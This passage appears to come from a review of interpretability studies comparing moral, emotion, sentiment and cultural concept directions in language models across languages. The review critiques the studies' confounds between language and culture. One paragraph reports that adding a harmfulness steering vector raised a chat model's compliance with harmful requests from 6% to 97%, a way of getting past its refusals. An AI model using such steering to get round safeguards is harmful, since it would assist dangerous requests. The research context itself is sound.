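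Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages are relatively small, and the last row of the table suggests that they may be no larger than the noise. Scores from two models of the same language also correlated at 0.90 on average. The single-language Arabic model's scores correlated more strongly with the German model's (0.89) than with those from the Arabic part of XLM-R (0.84). This is a rough baseline, since the models differ in training data and design. Still, if changing the language alters the scores no more than changing the model does, the correlations are no evidence of separate moral outlooks.

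The biggest gap in the multilingual model, between Arabic and Czech, probably comes from scarce data. These two had the least training text of the five languages in XLM-R (5.4 and 4.4 gigabytes). In their single-language models, which had 24 and 80 gigabytes, the correlation between them rose from 0.78 to 0.89. German and Chinese, however, correlated more strongly with English in XLM-R (0.95 and 0.94) than in the single-language models (0.89 and 0.91), which Hämmerl and colleagues read as possible interference from English.

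They also tested a version of XLM-R that other researchers had trained on sentences paired with their translations. In this training, the multilingual model learns from an English teacher model to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same vector. All pairs of languages in this version correlated at between 0.96 and 0.98. It was the only multilingual model that scored well in an earlier paper by the same group, *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, they could not tell how much of the agreement came from shared norms and how much from the training, and they asked whether aligning languages is even desirable where norms differ.

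The later study concludes that parallel training more or less removes cultural differences. Part of its argument is that the languages agree with each other better than any of them agrees with the raters, which suggests an artificial similarity to English. But the same is true of the single-language models. The English and Czech models share no parameters, yet they correlated at 0.92 with each other and at no more than 0.86 with the raters. Models can agree with each other more than with people because they make the same mistakes. The rise in correlation from 0.9 to 0.97 does show that parallel training made the scores more alike, but what it removed may have been mostly noise. The Arabic and Czech scores also came closer to the raters after parallel training, at 0.82 and 0.85. This could be because noise disappeared or because their scores shifted toward opinions that the raters share.

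### Misread words and a reworded questionnaire

Verbs in a template are easy to score, so Hämmerl and colleagues also tested German-English and Czech-English sentence pairs from film subtitles. For each combination of models, they read the 500 pairs whose scores differed most. The large differences seemed to come from errors. XLM-R gave *Pures Gift* ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word for a present. "I'll strangle you!" scored 0.90 in German and −0.62 in English. The English models rated "Traitors like you!" as good, apparently because it contains "like you". In Czech, sentences about murderers and crowbars got positive scores.

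The subtitles don't rule out cultural differences, because errors are likely to be concentrated among the largest gaps. If Czech and English speakers judged lying to a relative slightly differently, a subtitle pair about it would be much further down the list.

To compare the models with people, Hämmerl and colleagues used published translations of the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire and changed the wording by hand. Respondents rate "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" for its relevance to right and wrong. The researchers changed this to "Someone suffered emotionally" and reversed the sign of the score. They removed negations because the models handled them badly. Some other statements got scores of the wrong sign, so the researchers reversed their meaning. One became "One of the best things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal", again with the sign of the score reversed.

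The human answers came from earlier studies in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. None of the models reproduced the average answers of any country, or even the order in which people there ranked the five moral foundations. Some differences between the single-language models also appeared between languages within XLM-R. Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that the models encode different moral biases in different languages, and that these differences do not necessarily match differences between people.

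This questionnaire is a poor fit for these models because it measures how far a person agrees with a statement, whereas MoralDirection measures how good or bad the statement sounds. A person with strict moral views may agree strongly with "It can never be right to kill a human being", even though its words are grim. The questionnaire also contains two control items that identify careless respondents. One is the statement that it is better to do good than to do bad, and the models' scores for it ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive. A survey team would have excluded a person who answered like that. A mismatch between the models and the Czech average is therefore weak evidence about whether the models learned anything about Czech morals.

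### What could hide a cultural signal, and what could create one

Comparing the model's scores with the human verb ratings could hide a real difference in opinion, because the Mechanical Turk survey collected no data specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. If the Arabic scores matched Arab opinion perfectly but Arab opinion differed from that of the raters, the correlation would fall, and this would look like a defect of the model. Arabic's correlation of 0.77 is compatible with either explanation, and Hämmerl and colleagues suspect "some difference in attitude" that XLM-R captures badly.

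Machine translation could create a false difference between languages, because a wrong word changes the score in one language only. Even a correct translation could hide a real difference, because the translated list covers only what the English list covers. Nobody designed these statements to bring out cultural differences, and people nearly everywhere probably agree on most of the verbs. An item about cutting one's hair while in mourning would be a better test, but is unlikely to appear in a list of verbs that researchers chose for their obvious connotations in English. The extra training on MNLI, which used translations of English sentences, may also have made the model's scores more alike across the five languages.

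Errors from misread negation and look-alike words vary by language, so they mainly create false differences. They also add noise that could hide a modest real difference.

The human samples also limit the comparison, since they were mostly university samples of educated, left-leaning people and none came from an Arab country. In the German, Czech and American data, individuals or political camps differed more than countries did, so even a model that reproduced each country's average exactly would have shown only small differences between these three languages.

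The conclusion is therefore a sound warning against inferring Czech speakers' morals from a Czech direction, but it is weak evidence that the models contained no cultural content. Hämmerl and colleagues do cite a 2022 study by Arora and others that found a similar result with a different method. It turned survey questions into sentences with a blank for the model to fill, and the models' preferences mostly had very low correlations with people's answers.

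### Value vectors in three families of chat models

Two years later, Xu and colleagues compared directions for seven value concepts in much larger models, including three families trained on different mixes of languages. About 90% of LLaMA2's training text is English, Qwen's is mostly English and Chinese, and BLOOMZ's is spread more evenly across languages, with 30% in English.

Which languages have unusual directions depends on the model family. In BLOOMZ-7B1, the directions for the four languages with the least training text differed most from the rest. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, English was the outlier, while the other languages had similar directions. Both models' directions came from translations of the same English datasets, and the communities that speak these languages were the same, so if the language-specific components were mostly cultural, English should stand out in both models or in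 neither. The amount of training text explains the pattern better, though not completely. Spanish makes up nearly 11% of BLOOMZ's data, yet its directions were also inconsistent with those of other languages, and Xu and colleagues do not explain why.

The link with language families also varies between models. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, the similarity of directions correlated much more strongly with genetic relatedness (0.77) than with geographic closeness (0.21). Qwen-7B shows the same contrast with lower correlations (0.39 and 0.04), but in BLOOMZ-7B1 the two are nearly equal (0.36 and 0.31). A stronger correlation with relatedness would favour linguistic form over cultural contact as the explanation, but it hardly appears in BLOOMZ, whose training text is the most evenly spread across languages.

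Xu and colleagues also provide a baseline for interpreting cosines. Directions for the same concept in English and French had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.95 in the three models with about seven billion parameters. Directions for different concepts, such as fairness and toxicity, had cosines of about 0.5, both within English and between English and French. Two random directions would have a cosine near 0, so the seven concepts seem to share something, perhaps a general contrast between good and bad. A cosine of 0.6 between the fairness directions of two languages would therefore be only a little higher than the cosine between directions for different concepts.

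These directions are partly American in content because the fairness examples come from StereoSet, an English dataset of stereotypes. In one pair, the mother is outside doing yardwork (fair) or in the kitchen cooking (a stereotype). Translating such pairs into Tamil or Finnish gives a direction in that language for departures from the English dataset's stereotypes. The comparison leaves out stereotypes that exist only in Finland, so the method could find high agreement whatever Finns consider unfair.

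To test whether each language needs its own direction, Xu and colleagues applied one language's vector to another language's test pairs. In LLaMA2-chat-7B and Qwen-chat-7B, the vector from a language with a lot of training text often did at least as well as the target language's own, and the reverse was rarer. In BLOOMZ-7B1, transfer worked in both directions, except for the languages with the least data. When an English vector sorts the Catalan pairs better than the Catalan vector does, the Catalan vector's language-specific component probably makes it less accurate.

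They suggest that failures of transfer could reveal disagreements about values. The failures here can't, because the Catalan pairs use the labels of the English originals. The same procedure would be informative about such disagreements if Catalan speakers labeled the pairs.

Steering gave a similar result for harmfulness. Without intervention, LLaMA2-chat-7B complied with 6% of harmful requests in languages other than English. Adding a vector from the request's own language raised this to 97%, compared with 94% for the English vector. The language-specific component added about three points at most, and part of that may come from tuning the strength and layers for each language. But harmfulness is probably the concept least likely to show a cultural difference, since the requests concern things like bombs and hacking. In the recognition test, scores for harmfulness were at or near 100% in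 most languages, compared with 65% to 85% for utilitarianism or fairness in the better-represented languages.

### Moral foundations inside newer models

More recent work uses better models and a more detailed account of morality, but in English. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies 14 models from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It uses about 200 short scenarios for each of the five moral foundations and, for comparison, a set of scenarios that break a social convention without being immoral. The direction for each foundation is the difference of means between its scenarios and the comparison scenarios.

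Yu and colleagues then projected Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. In the seven models without chat training, all 35 combinations of model and foundation separated the labelled posts from the social-norm baseline, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The largest separation was for purity in Qwen2.5-7B. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a post about purity would outscore a baseline text about 69% of the time in that model, compared with 50% by chance. Authority had the strongest typical separation, at 0.39 standard deviations, or about 61%. These numbers are probably a little too high, because Yu and colleagues report the layer with the largest separation for each combination.

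The directions also influence answers. Adding a foundation's vector while the model answered the MFQ-2, the newer moral foundations questionnaire, raised the score for that foundation, and subtracting it lowered the score. The response was close to linear in 68 of 70 combinations. This is much better evidence than Hämmerl and colleagues had that a moral direction has an effect in the model, and it doesn't depend on whether a sentence sounds good or bad. The moral-foundation vignettes were not consistently more negative in tone than the social-norm vignettes, according to an automatic sentiment measure.

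Chat training changed the directions in ways that would complicate a comparison between languages. It increased the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.35 and reduced all five separations in Qwen2.5-7B. Before chat training, moral texts in Llama-3.1-8B scored below the baseline in 33% of layers, on average across foundations, and chat training cut this to 4%. If most of that training is in English, it could stabilise the English direction more than the Hindi one, and the resulting gap would not reflect Indian morality. A Hindi replication should therefore include the models from before chat training.

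Yu and colleagues also split the directions into finer parts with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a sum of a few features out of many thousands. The care direction in Llama-3.1-8B contained separate clusters for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, adding the ten features closest to a foundation's direction changed the answers more than adding the whole direction did. Comparing such features between languages might show what a language-specific component consists of, which a cosine can't show. For example, a feature for verb endings would suggest that the component encodes linguistic form, while one for deference to grandparents would suggest content.

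The method would need to change before anyone used it in other languages. It defines purity by contrast with breaches of convention, but communities differ on which breaches are moral and which are only conventional. Getting a haircut after a father's death is a moral matter for the Brahmins in the older study and at most a question of custom for most Americans. A purity direction built from an American list of conventions would apply the American distinction to every language.

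### Moral meaning after translation

Most multilingual comparisons rely on translated texts, so it matters how much moral meaning survives translation. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had a Claude Sonnet model translate 51,744 morally labelled Reddit and Twitter posts from English into Polish. He then trained simple linear classifiers in each language to predict the moral labels from sentence vectors, and measured the chance that a post with a given label outscores one without it. On both the Reddit and the Twitter posts, this chance was 0.001 to 0.019 lower in Polish, depending on the moral foundation. For care on Reddit, for example, it was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish.

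The sentence vectors came from LaBSE, an encoder trained to give translations similar vectors, which made a small gap more likely. Skórski checked this by training a different model end to end on each language and still reported gaps below 0.02.

Authority had the largest gap in both collections (0.016 on Reddit and 0.019 on Twitter). Skórski attributes this to differences in how Polish speakers express authority rather than to translation errors. The data can't support this explanation, because English speakers wrote the posts and annotators labeled the English originals. The only possible source of Polish views on authority is what the encoder learned from Polish text. The gap could equally come from phrases that lost a cue in translation. Skórski acknowledges that measuring a cultural shift would require Polish annotators.

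Translation also changed the tone in places. In one post, "sleeping with her" became a much coarser Polish phrase. This hardly matters for a classifier of moral topics, but it would shift a score for offensiveness or politeness.

Given this result, translation errors are unlikely to create large false differences in the studies of moral directions, at least between English and a language with as much text as Polish. For Hausa and Yoruba, Said and colleagues found low cosines between directions from translated and native texts. Even accurate translation can hide real differences, because an American's post translated into Polish still expresses an American's morals. The result also doesn't show whether the two languages share a direction, because Skórski trained a separate classifier for each language, and two classifiers can work equally well with different directions.

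### The comparison nobody has made

The studies described here that use models from 2024 or later examine moral directions in English and moral answers in several languages. The studies that compare moral directions between languages use the older models XLM-R, LLaMA2, BLOOMZ and the first Qwen models. None of these studies compares moral directions from several languages in a recent model with the judgments of each language's speakers.

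Part of that test can be done in one language. In CREHate, people from five countries labelled the same English posts as hateful or not. A researcher could compute one direction from the American labels and another from the Singaporean ones, using the same activations for both. Script, grammar and the amount of training text would be identical, so any difference between the directions would come from the labels. Comparing directions from two random panels of annotators would show how much of that difference is due to chance. This would measure how much a cultural disagreement of realistic size can rotate a direction, which one would want to know before attributing the gap between a Czech and an Arabic direction to culture.

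## Emotion, sentiment and politeness directions compared across languages

Emotion is easier to study than morality in one respect, because psychologists have collected ratings of thousands of words in several languages. Researchers who have compared emotion directions in more recent models mostly find strong agreement between languages. How much we can learn about culture from this agreement depends largely on who labelled the texts.

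### Sentiment from translated word lists

The highest cosines come from *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, which built sentiment directions from single words and short phrases. The researchers took an English list that people had rated for valence (pleasantness) from 0 to 1 and kept the entries above 0.8 and below 0.2. They did the same with machine translations of the list in ten other languages. Each direction is the usual difference of means. One pooled the words of all 11 languages, and the others each used a single language.

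In Gemma-3, every single-language vector they compared had a cosine between 0.982 and 0.997 with the pooled vector. In Llama-3.2, the cosine was above 0.99 for English, German, Chinese and Indonesian. Javanese agreed less well in two of the three models:

| Cosine of the Javanese vector with | Gemma-3 | Llama-3.2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the pooled vector | 0.987 | 0.970 | 0.937 |
| the English vector | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.912 |

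As with the machine-translated data of Xu and colleagues, these figures are nearly useless as evidence about culture because the translated lists keep the English valence scores as labels. The researchers admit this and call the universality of their vectors "mathematical rather than cultural".

The gap between Javanese and the other languages doesn't look cultural either. Most Javanese speakers live in Indonesia and also speak Indonesian, yet in Llama-3.2 the Indonesian vector matches the pooled one almost perfectly and the Javanese one does not. The scarcity of Javanese training text is a more likely reason. Some of the gap may also be estimation error, but one would need to measure split-half agreement to judge how much.

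Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, which differs greatly between languages. In Qwen-3, the Chinese vector reaches a length of about 1,150, while the Javanese vector stays below 200. In Llama-3.2, the lengths are about 24 and less than 5. Both vectors come from translations of the same words, so the same difference in pleasantness moves a Javanese activation less than about a fifth as far as a Chinese one. In measurement-invariance terms, the loadings in the two languages are roughly proportional but far from equal. A mildly pleasant Chinese word might therefore have a higher projection score than any Javanese word.

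Part of this may be due to tokenization. Qwen-3 splits the same test sentences into an average of 14.5 tokens in Javanese and 8.5 in English. The researchers represent each word by the average of its tokens, some of which probably carry little meaning.

The unequal lengths also inflate some of the cosines. If two vectors are at right angles and one is five times as long as the other, their average has a cosine of 0.98 with the long one and only 0.20 with the short one. So the Chinese vector would have a fairly high cosine with a pooled vector even if the other languages' vectors pointed in different directions. The direct comparison of English with Javanese avoids this problem, and its lowest value, 0.912, is still high.

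### Emotion in texts that people wrote

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, used texts that people had written in each language. Their eight emotion-labelled collections include English Reddit comments, English and Spanish tweets, Italian comments from YouTube and Facebook, French journalism for children, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. As a reference, they used a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences rewritten to express various emotions.

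They looked for an emotional subspace, a small set of directions that together describe differences between emotions, where a concept direction describes only one. To find it, they took the directions along which the activations of the synthetic sentences vary most. They then averaged the activations for each emotion in each collection and measured the cosine between this average and the one for the same emotion in the reference. The averages over emotions and layers were:

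| | English texts | Texts in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| OLMo 2, base | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2, instruct | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Ministral | 0.94 | 0.93 |

English has hardly any advantage, which Reichman and colleagues take as evidence of a universal emotional subspace. But the cosines only compare each collection with the reference, and two vectors that both have a cosine of 0.84 with a third can have a cosine as low as 0.41 with each other. The sadness directions for Hindi and Italian could therefore differ a lot and still be consistent with this table. Combining five languages in one column also hides any single language that stands out.

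Other measurements show less agreement. A linear probe that read the emotion from activations in the subspace was right for only 39% to 47% of texts, though this is above chance. Distances between activations were often stretched or squeezed compared with the reference, so Reichman and colleagues limit their claim to directions. Distances matter because communities may differ in which emotions they consider close to each other. However, English texts were distorted too. In the instruct version of OLMo 2, the distortion was severe in 47% of layers for English texts and 51% for the other texts.

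The German plays and the Hindi stories were among the texts that fitted the subspace less well. Reichman and colleagues attribute this to scarce training data for such texts. Models are trained on plenty of modern German, but these plays differ from it in age and genre. A comparison that labelled the collection only "German" might have led readers to attribute the weaker fit to the language or its speakers.

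The main axis of the subspace runs from anger and fear to happiness and excitement, so it resembles valence, while something like arousal appears only on the fourth axis. This fits the human data, in which English and Polish raters agreed most on what is pleasant. The pattern may also arise simply because pleasant and unpleasant texts differ more starkly than calm and agitated ones, and stark contrasts raise cosines, as they did for Mathewson's word pairs.

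Agreement with a reference also does not show whether the shared space is universal or merely English. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar et al., 2023) argued that it was English in the models of that time. The paper found that emotion embeddings from encoders such as XLM-R were Anglocentric, and that chat models such as ChatGPT reflected Western norms even when prompted in another language. A model that represented Hindi emotions as if they were English ones would agree closely with an English reference, and only judgments from Hindi speakers could reveal the error.

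### Features that predict English and Chinese ratings

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with ratings from speakers of two languages. They used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into a few features that each tend to represent one recognisable idea.

The researchers worked separately in English and Chinese. For each of 26 emotions, they took words that people associate with the emotion's name and kept up to ten whose features were most similar to the name's. All the features these words activated made up that language's "emotion space". In Gemma-2-9B, the English space had 8,249 features and the Chinese space had 7,947.

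They then trained a predictor based on decision trees to estimate how people had rated 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words for valence and arousal. They compared three sets of features, in two models and several layers:

- all the features of the autoencoder,
- the features in both emotion spaces,
- the features in neither space.

The features in both spaces predicted the ratings about as well as all features together, and clearly better than the features in neither. This was true within a language and from one language to the other. Valence was easier to predict than arousal, and predictions were less accurate across languages than within one.

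The first result suggests that the emotional information in the two languages overlaps a lot, but the spaces are too large for the overlap to mean much by itself. Each contains about half of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features, and two random halves would share about 4,000. The features outside both spaces are also a weak control, because none of them responded to any of the emotion words. Many may respond to hardly any single word, and so would predict nothing about any kind of word. A fairer control would use features that respond to neutral words.

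The drop in accuracy between languages is more relevant to culture. Wu and colleagues suggest that emotion may be partly universal and partly specific to a culture or language, and say that the two are hard to separate. The drop could also come from features that respond to Chinese characters or English spelling, or from the words chosen for the two lists.

Comparing human ratings across languages would give a baseline. If English ratings of words correlate at only 0.8 with Chinese ratings of their translations, some of the drop when a predictor trained on English ratings is tested on Chinese ones would reflect real disagreement between people. A further test could use only the words that Chinese speakers rate as more pleasant than English speakers do. If the model's features also shift towards pleasantness in Chinese for those words, the model has learned something about the difference between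 the two groups.

The study doesn't compare directions, because its predictor is made of decision trees, which can combine features in any way. It also doesn't show that the model itself arranges emotions by valence. Similar emotions were close together in maps of the emotion words, but Wu and colleagues gave the mapping method the emotion labels, which account for part of this pattern.

### Why Mandarin stories stand apart

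*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a difference between languages. It covers a much larger set of directions, with vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception or compassion and cruelty. Two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote roughly two million short stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. For each pair, the models invented a situation and told it twice, once to illustrate each side. The concept vector is again a difference of means, with activations averaged over all tokens after the first 50.

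Most of their results show overlap between languages. Vectors from four languages sorted the fifth language's stories almost perfectly. The median AUROC, the chance that a story from the positive side outscores one from the negative side, was at least 0.997 in all three models. Some vectors also carried over to languages absent from the stories. Adding the cooperation vector to Qwen3-8B's activations makes the model more likely to produce the Korean word for "together" and the Japanese word for "mutually".

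The directions did differ between languages, with a median cosine of about 0.95 between a vector from one language and the vector from the other four. Estimation error explains little of this difference, because two vectors from separate sets of 250 stories per side had a median cosine of about 0.99. Genre and the model that wrote the stories had larger effects than language. Changing the genre lowered the cosine to about 0.92, and changing the model lowered it to 0.87. A researcher who used one model's stories for English and another's for Mandarin would find a large difference that had nothing to do with either language.

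Scherbakov and colleagues then took single pairs of stories and subtracted one activation from the other, which cancelled the constant effect of the script. The Mandarin differences still formed their own cluster. In four example concepts, the AUROC for telling them apart from the other languages was between 0.98 and 1.00. Over all 1,036 concepts, the median AUROC was 0.942 in Qwen3-8B (at layer 18), 0.979 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.990 in Gemma-2-9B.

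Even a tiny displacement can give a perfect AUROC if it is consistent and the groups vary little in that direction. Scherbakov and colleagues report that the offset, the Mandarin vector minus the vector of the other four languages, is 9% to 12% as long as the overall concept vector. That would put the cosine between Mandarin and the rest at 0.99 or higher. But the typical cosine between languages is 0.95, which requires an offset of nearly 30% or more, and Mandarin is unlikely to be closer to the other languages than they are to each other. The true size is uncertain, but both figures are modest.

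The displacement could have at least four causes, which predict different things:

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What the study shows |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic form | The separation exists before the model processes any context, and appears for most concepts | The median AUROC is at least 0.97 at the embedding layer, and 850 of 1,036 concepts exceed 0.9 at layer 18 |
| Translation | Stories written in Mandarin and stories translated into it give different vectors | The models wrote directly in Mandarin, but from situations described in English; there are no translated stories to compare |
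| Story content | The separation shrinks when every language tells the same stories | The models invented new situations for each language |
| Culture | The separation is largest for disputed concepts, and speakers disagree in the same way | There is no breakdown by type of concept, and there are no human raters |

The separation between languages at the embedding layer is the strongest evidence that the language-specific parts encode linguistic form. A token's activation there depends only on which token it is, so differences between averaged Mandarin stories are combinations of Mandarin token vectors, and those between English stories are combinations of English ones. These differences would look unlike each other even if the stories were perfect translations, so their separation at this layer is not evidence of what Mandarin speakers think of honesty. In Qwen3-8B the separation is slightly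 weaker at layer 18 than at the start, which is consistent with the model partly merging the languages as it processes the text.

The offsets for different concepts also resemble each other. One direction accounts for 18% to 25% of their variation, so the vectors for unrelated concepts shift partly the same way in Mandarin. A cultural difference about family duty should not also shift the vector for correct computer code. However, the shared direction has a cosine of about 0.33 with the average of all the concept vectors, which mostly runs from good to bad. The Mandarin stories may therefore also contrast good and bad more strongly or more weakly than the others, which could be a difference in content.

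One would look for culture in the remaining 75% or more of the variation, but that part also reflects the content of the stories. If the Mandarin stories about loyalty were mostly about families and the English ones mostly about friends, the two vectors would differ in a way that looks cultural. But that difference would reflect the habits of the two models that wrote the stories, both from Chinese companies. They wrote the stories in every language from the same short definition of each concept.

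Translating the Mandarin stories into English and the English stories into Mandarin would separate the effects of form and content. If the displacement appears in all Mandarin text, including translations from English, it is due to form. If it remains when the Mandarin stories are translated into English, it is due to content. Adding stories in Japanese, which uses many of the same characters, would show how much of the displacement depends on the characters themselves.

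A test that takes less work is also possible, because the collection is public. The collection includes groups of concepts on individualism, hierarchy and "honor, shame and facework", and others on code and debugging. If culture contributes much, the Mandarin offsets should be larger for the social concepts than for the technical ones. The test would have to check for estimation error, because the six concepts on honour and shame were among the slowest to give stable vectors in all three models. The two sides of each of these pairs use similar words, and pairs like that needed more stories.

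### Politeness, offence and refusal

Differences between languages should be easier to see for politeness than for sentiment, because many languages build politeness into their grammar or vocabulary. Javanese has separate words for the same thing at different levels of respect. For example, "eat" is *mangan* when talking to a friend, but *nedha* or *dhahar* in more respectful speech. The test sentences for the sentiment vectors were translated by a model instructed to use only casual Javanese and Sundanese, which avoids mixing levels of respect into a test of sentiment. For politeness, the choice of respect level would strongly affect the result, because a direction built from respectful and casual Javanese sentences would largely separate two vocabularies.

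The concept closest to politeness in the story collection is formality, as opposed to casualness. Its vector is among the least sensitive to how the story is presented to the model, and it picks out many examples in real conversations and web pages. But formality differs from politeness, since a person can be formally rude, and the warm Mandarin invitation in which the host threatens to get angry if the guest stays away is both casual and polite. The vector also averages over languages that mark formality differently. German, Russian and Spanish have formal and informal words for "you" with different verb forms, while English makes neither distinction.

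Havaldar and colleagues compared politeness in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese in *Comparing Styles across Languages* (2023). They built a dataset in these languages, trained models to predict politeness, and measured how much each word contributed to the predictions. They then grouped the words into categories that exist in all four languages, so that the contributions could be compared. This method resembles the comparison of tweets and Weibo posts, except that the weights come from a model.

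The method is more informative than a cosine about how two languages differ, because its categories, such as gratitude and apology, are interpretable. But its weights have the same weakness as the Twitter and Weibo correlations, because they partly depend on how common a category is in each language's texts.

None of the studies in this section checks a politeness or offensiveness direction against ratings by annotators from different countries. Wu and colleagues come closest because they had ratings from English and Chinese speakers, but they studied emotion words, and their predictor has no single direction.

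Researchers have found that chat models use much the same direction to refuse harmful requests in many languages. This finding is about how models refuse, and speakers of different languages may still disagree about what should be refused. For example, a joke about a king may be harmless in one country and a crime in another. A model could refuse to write the joke in one language and agree in the other, and still have a single refusal direction, since the languages would differ only in whether the request activates it. Even if a model refused the same requests in every language, that wouldn't show that people agree about harm, because its developers may have trained it to follow one policy everywhere.

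## Interventions that try to separate culture from language inside the model

If the politeness directions of two languages have a cosine of 0.9, the part that differs might change the model's answers, or it might be a by-product of verb endings with no effect on the output. Researchers can find out by changing the activations and watching the output. They can steer the model, set some neurons to zero (ablation), or copy an activation from one prompt into the processing of another (patching).

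Suppose a researcher has found a set of neurons that seems to carry Persian culture, and sets them to zero. The neurons could hold cultural content or linguistic form, and a crossed design tells the two apart:

| Test text | If the neurons hold cultural content | If they hold linguistic form |
|---|---|---|
| Persian text about Iran | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| English text about Iran | Gets worse | Unchanged |
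| Persian text about France | Unchanged | Gets worse |

Interventions need a second kind of control. Any large disturbance makes a model worse or changes its answers, so researchers have to compare the intervention with adding a random vector of the same length or setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero.

### Neurons that respond to one culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a culture but not to its language. They paired English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian with one culture each. To find language neurons, they ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language through each model. To find culture neurons, they used ten million tokens per culture from MUREL, a collection of 85.2 million tokens that they assembled from 69 existing datasets. MUREL includes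 proverbs, idioms, survey statements about values, etiquette rules, poetry, slang and dialects.

For each neuron, they measured the share $q^m$ of tokens from culture $m$ on which its activation is above zero. They scaled the six shares to sum to 1 and computed the entropy:

$$\tilde q^m = \frac{q^m}{\sum_{m'} q^{m'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_m \tilde q^m \log \tilde q^m$$

The entropy is low when the neuron is active mostly in one culture. For example, a neuron active on 60% of German tokens and 2% of the tokens of each other culture has an entropy of 0.64. A neuron equally active in all six cultures has the maximum entropy, log 6, or about 1.79. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as culture neurons, and they found language neurons with the same calculation on Wikipedia. They then removed each language's neurons from the matching culture's list and called the rest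 "pure" culture neurons. Across four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure on average.

Setting a culture's neurons to zero raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on held-out text from that culture, but hardly changed it for the other five cultures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pure neurons alone produced about 76% of the increase. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero had a negligible effect.

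The random control shows that the selected neurons matter for these texts, but the neurons may not encode information about culture. Each culture's texts appear to be in that culture's language. For example, the German part turns a World Values Survey question into a German sentence meaning "Family is important in my life." The Persian texts therefore differ from the German ones in language as well as culture, so any neuron that responds to the Persian language itself will look like a neuron for Persian culture.

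The subtraction can leave some of this confound in place, because Wikipedia may not activate every neuron that the model uses to process Persian. Encyclopedia articles contain little dialogue, slang or verse, all of which are common in MUREL. A neuron that responds to the informal German *du* ("you"), for example, would rarely be active on German Wikipedia. The method only counts a neuron as language-specific if it reaches a minimum level of activity in at least one language, so it would leave this neuron off the language list and count it as pure German culture. A neuron that just misses the 1% cut-off on Wikipedia but just makes it on MUREL would also count as pure.

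The same weakness could explain why 56.7% of the neurons produce 76% of the effect. Subtraction favours neurons that MUREL activates and Wikipedia does not, and the test text comes from MUREL. A useful baseline would run the procedure on two collections per language with no particular cultural content, such as Wikipedia and software manuals. If about half of the neurons also remained after subtraction in that baseline, the 56.7% figure would not be evidence that the neurons encode culture.

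Namazifard and Galke also found no pure neuron common to all six cultures, and concluded that cultural representations are highly specific. Their selection method makes this result almost inevitable, because a neuron that is active in every culture has high entropy and is therefore excluded.

The experiment covers only the first row of the table above. Testing English texts about Iran and Persian texts about France would have shown which column the pure neurons belong in.

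### Steering with a stated country

When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answers green, the usual colour there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from similar cases for Turkey, Russia, France, Bangladesh and the United States. The questions ask which name the user is likely to have or which drink is most common locally, and each offers two answers. For every country except the United States, one answer is local and the other American.

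The explicit–implicit localisation gap is the accuracy on English prompts that include a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", minus the accuracy on prompts in the local language without one. Gemma 2 9B scored 88% on the first kind of prompt and 60% on the second, and GPT-4o scored 89% and 78%. Because the prompt language and the stated country both change, the gap also includes any weakness of the model in the local language. This probably matters most for Bengali, where the gap reached 68 points in one small model.

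Language skills alone don't explain the gap. In a further test, telling Gemma 2 9B which language the user was speaking, without naming a country, raised its accuracy from 60% to 84%. The model evidently associates Turkish with Turkey, but a prompt in Turkish often isn't enough to trigger that association. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same hint raised accuracy only from 56% to 65%, while naming the country raised it to 90%.

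To get a steering vector for Turkey in Gemma 2 9B, Veselovsky and colleagues collected prompts that the model answered with the Turkish answer when they included the sentence "I live in Turkey" and with the American one when they didn't. They subtracted the mean last-token activation without the sentence from the mean with it. Both sets of prompts are in the same language, so the effects of script and grammar largely cancel and the vector mainly represents the stated country. They computed the vectors once from English prompts and once from translated prompts. The table shows the share of local answers to questions that state no country.

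| | No steering | Vector from English prompts | Vector from translated prompts | Average of the other countries' vectors | Country stated, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 63% | 74% | 79% | 69% | 89% |
| France | 55% | 61% | 65% | 59% | 88% |
| Russia | 53% | 79% | 76% | 69% | 88% |
| Turkey | 56% | 76% | 70% | 68% | 92% |

Vectors from English prompts also worked on prompts in the other languages, so the information they add about Russia or Turkey doesn't depend on Russian or Turkish. Vectors computed only from the questions about names also worked on the other kinds of question. The results probably overstate somewhat how well the vectors work, because the researchers picked the best layer and strength for each country.

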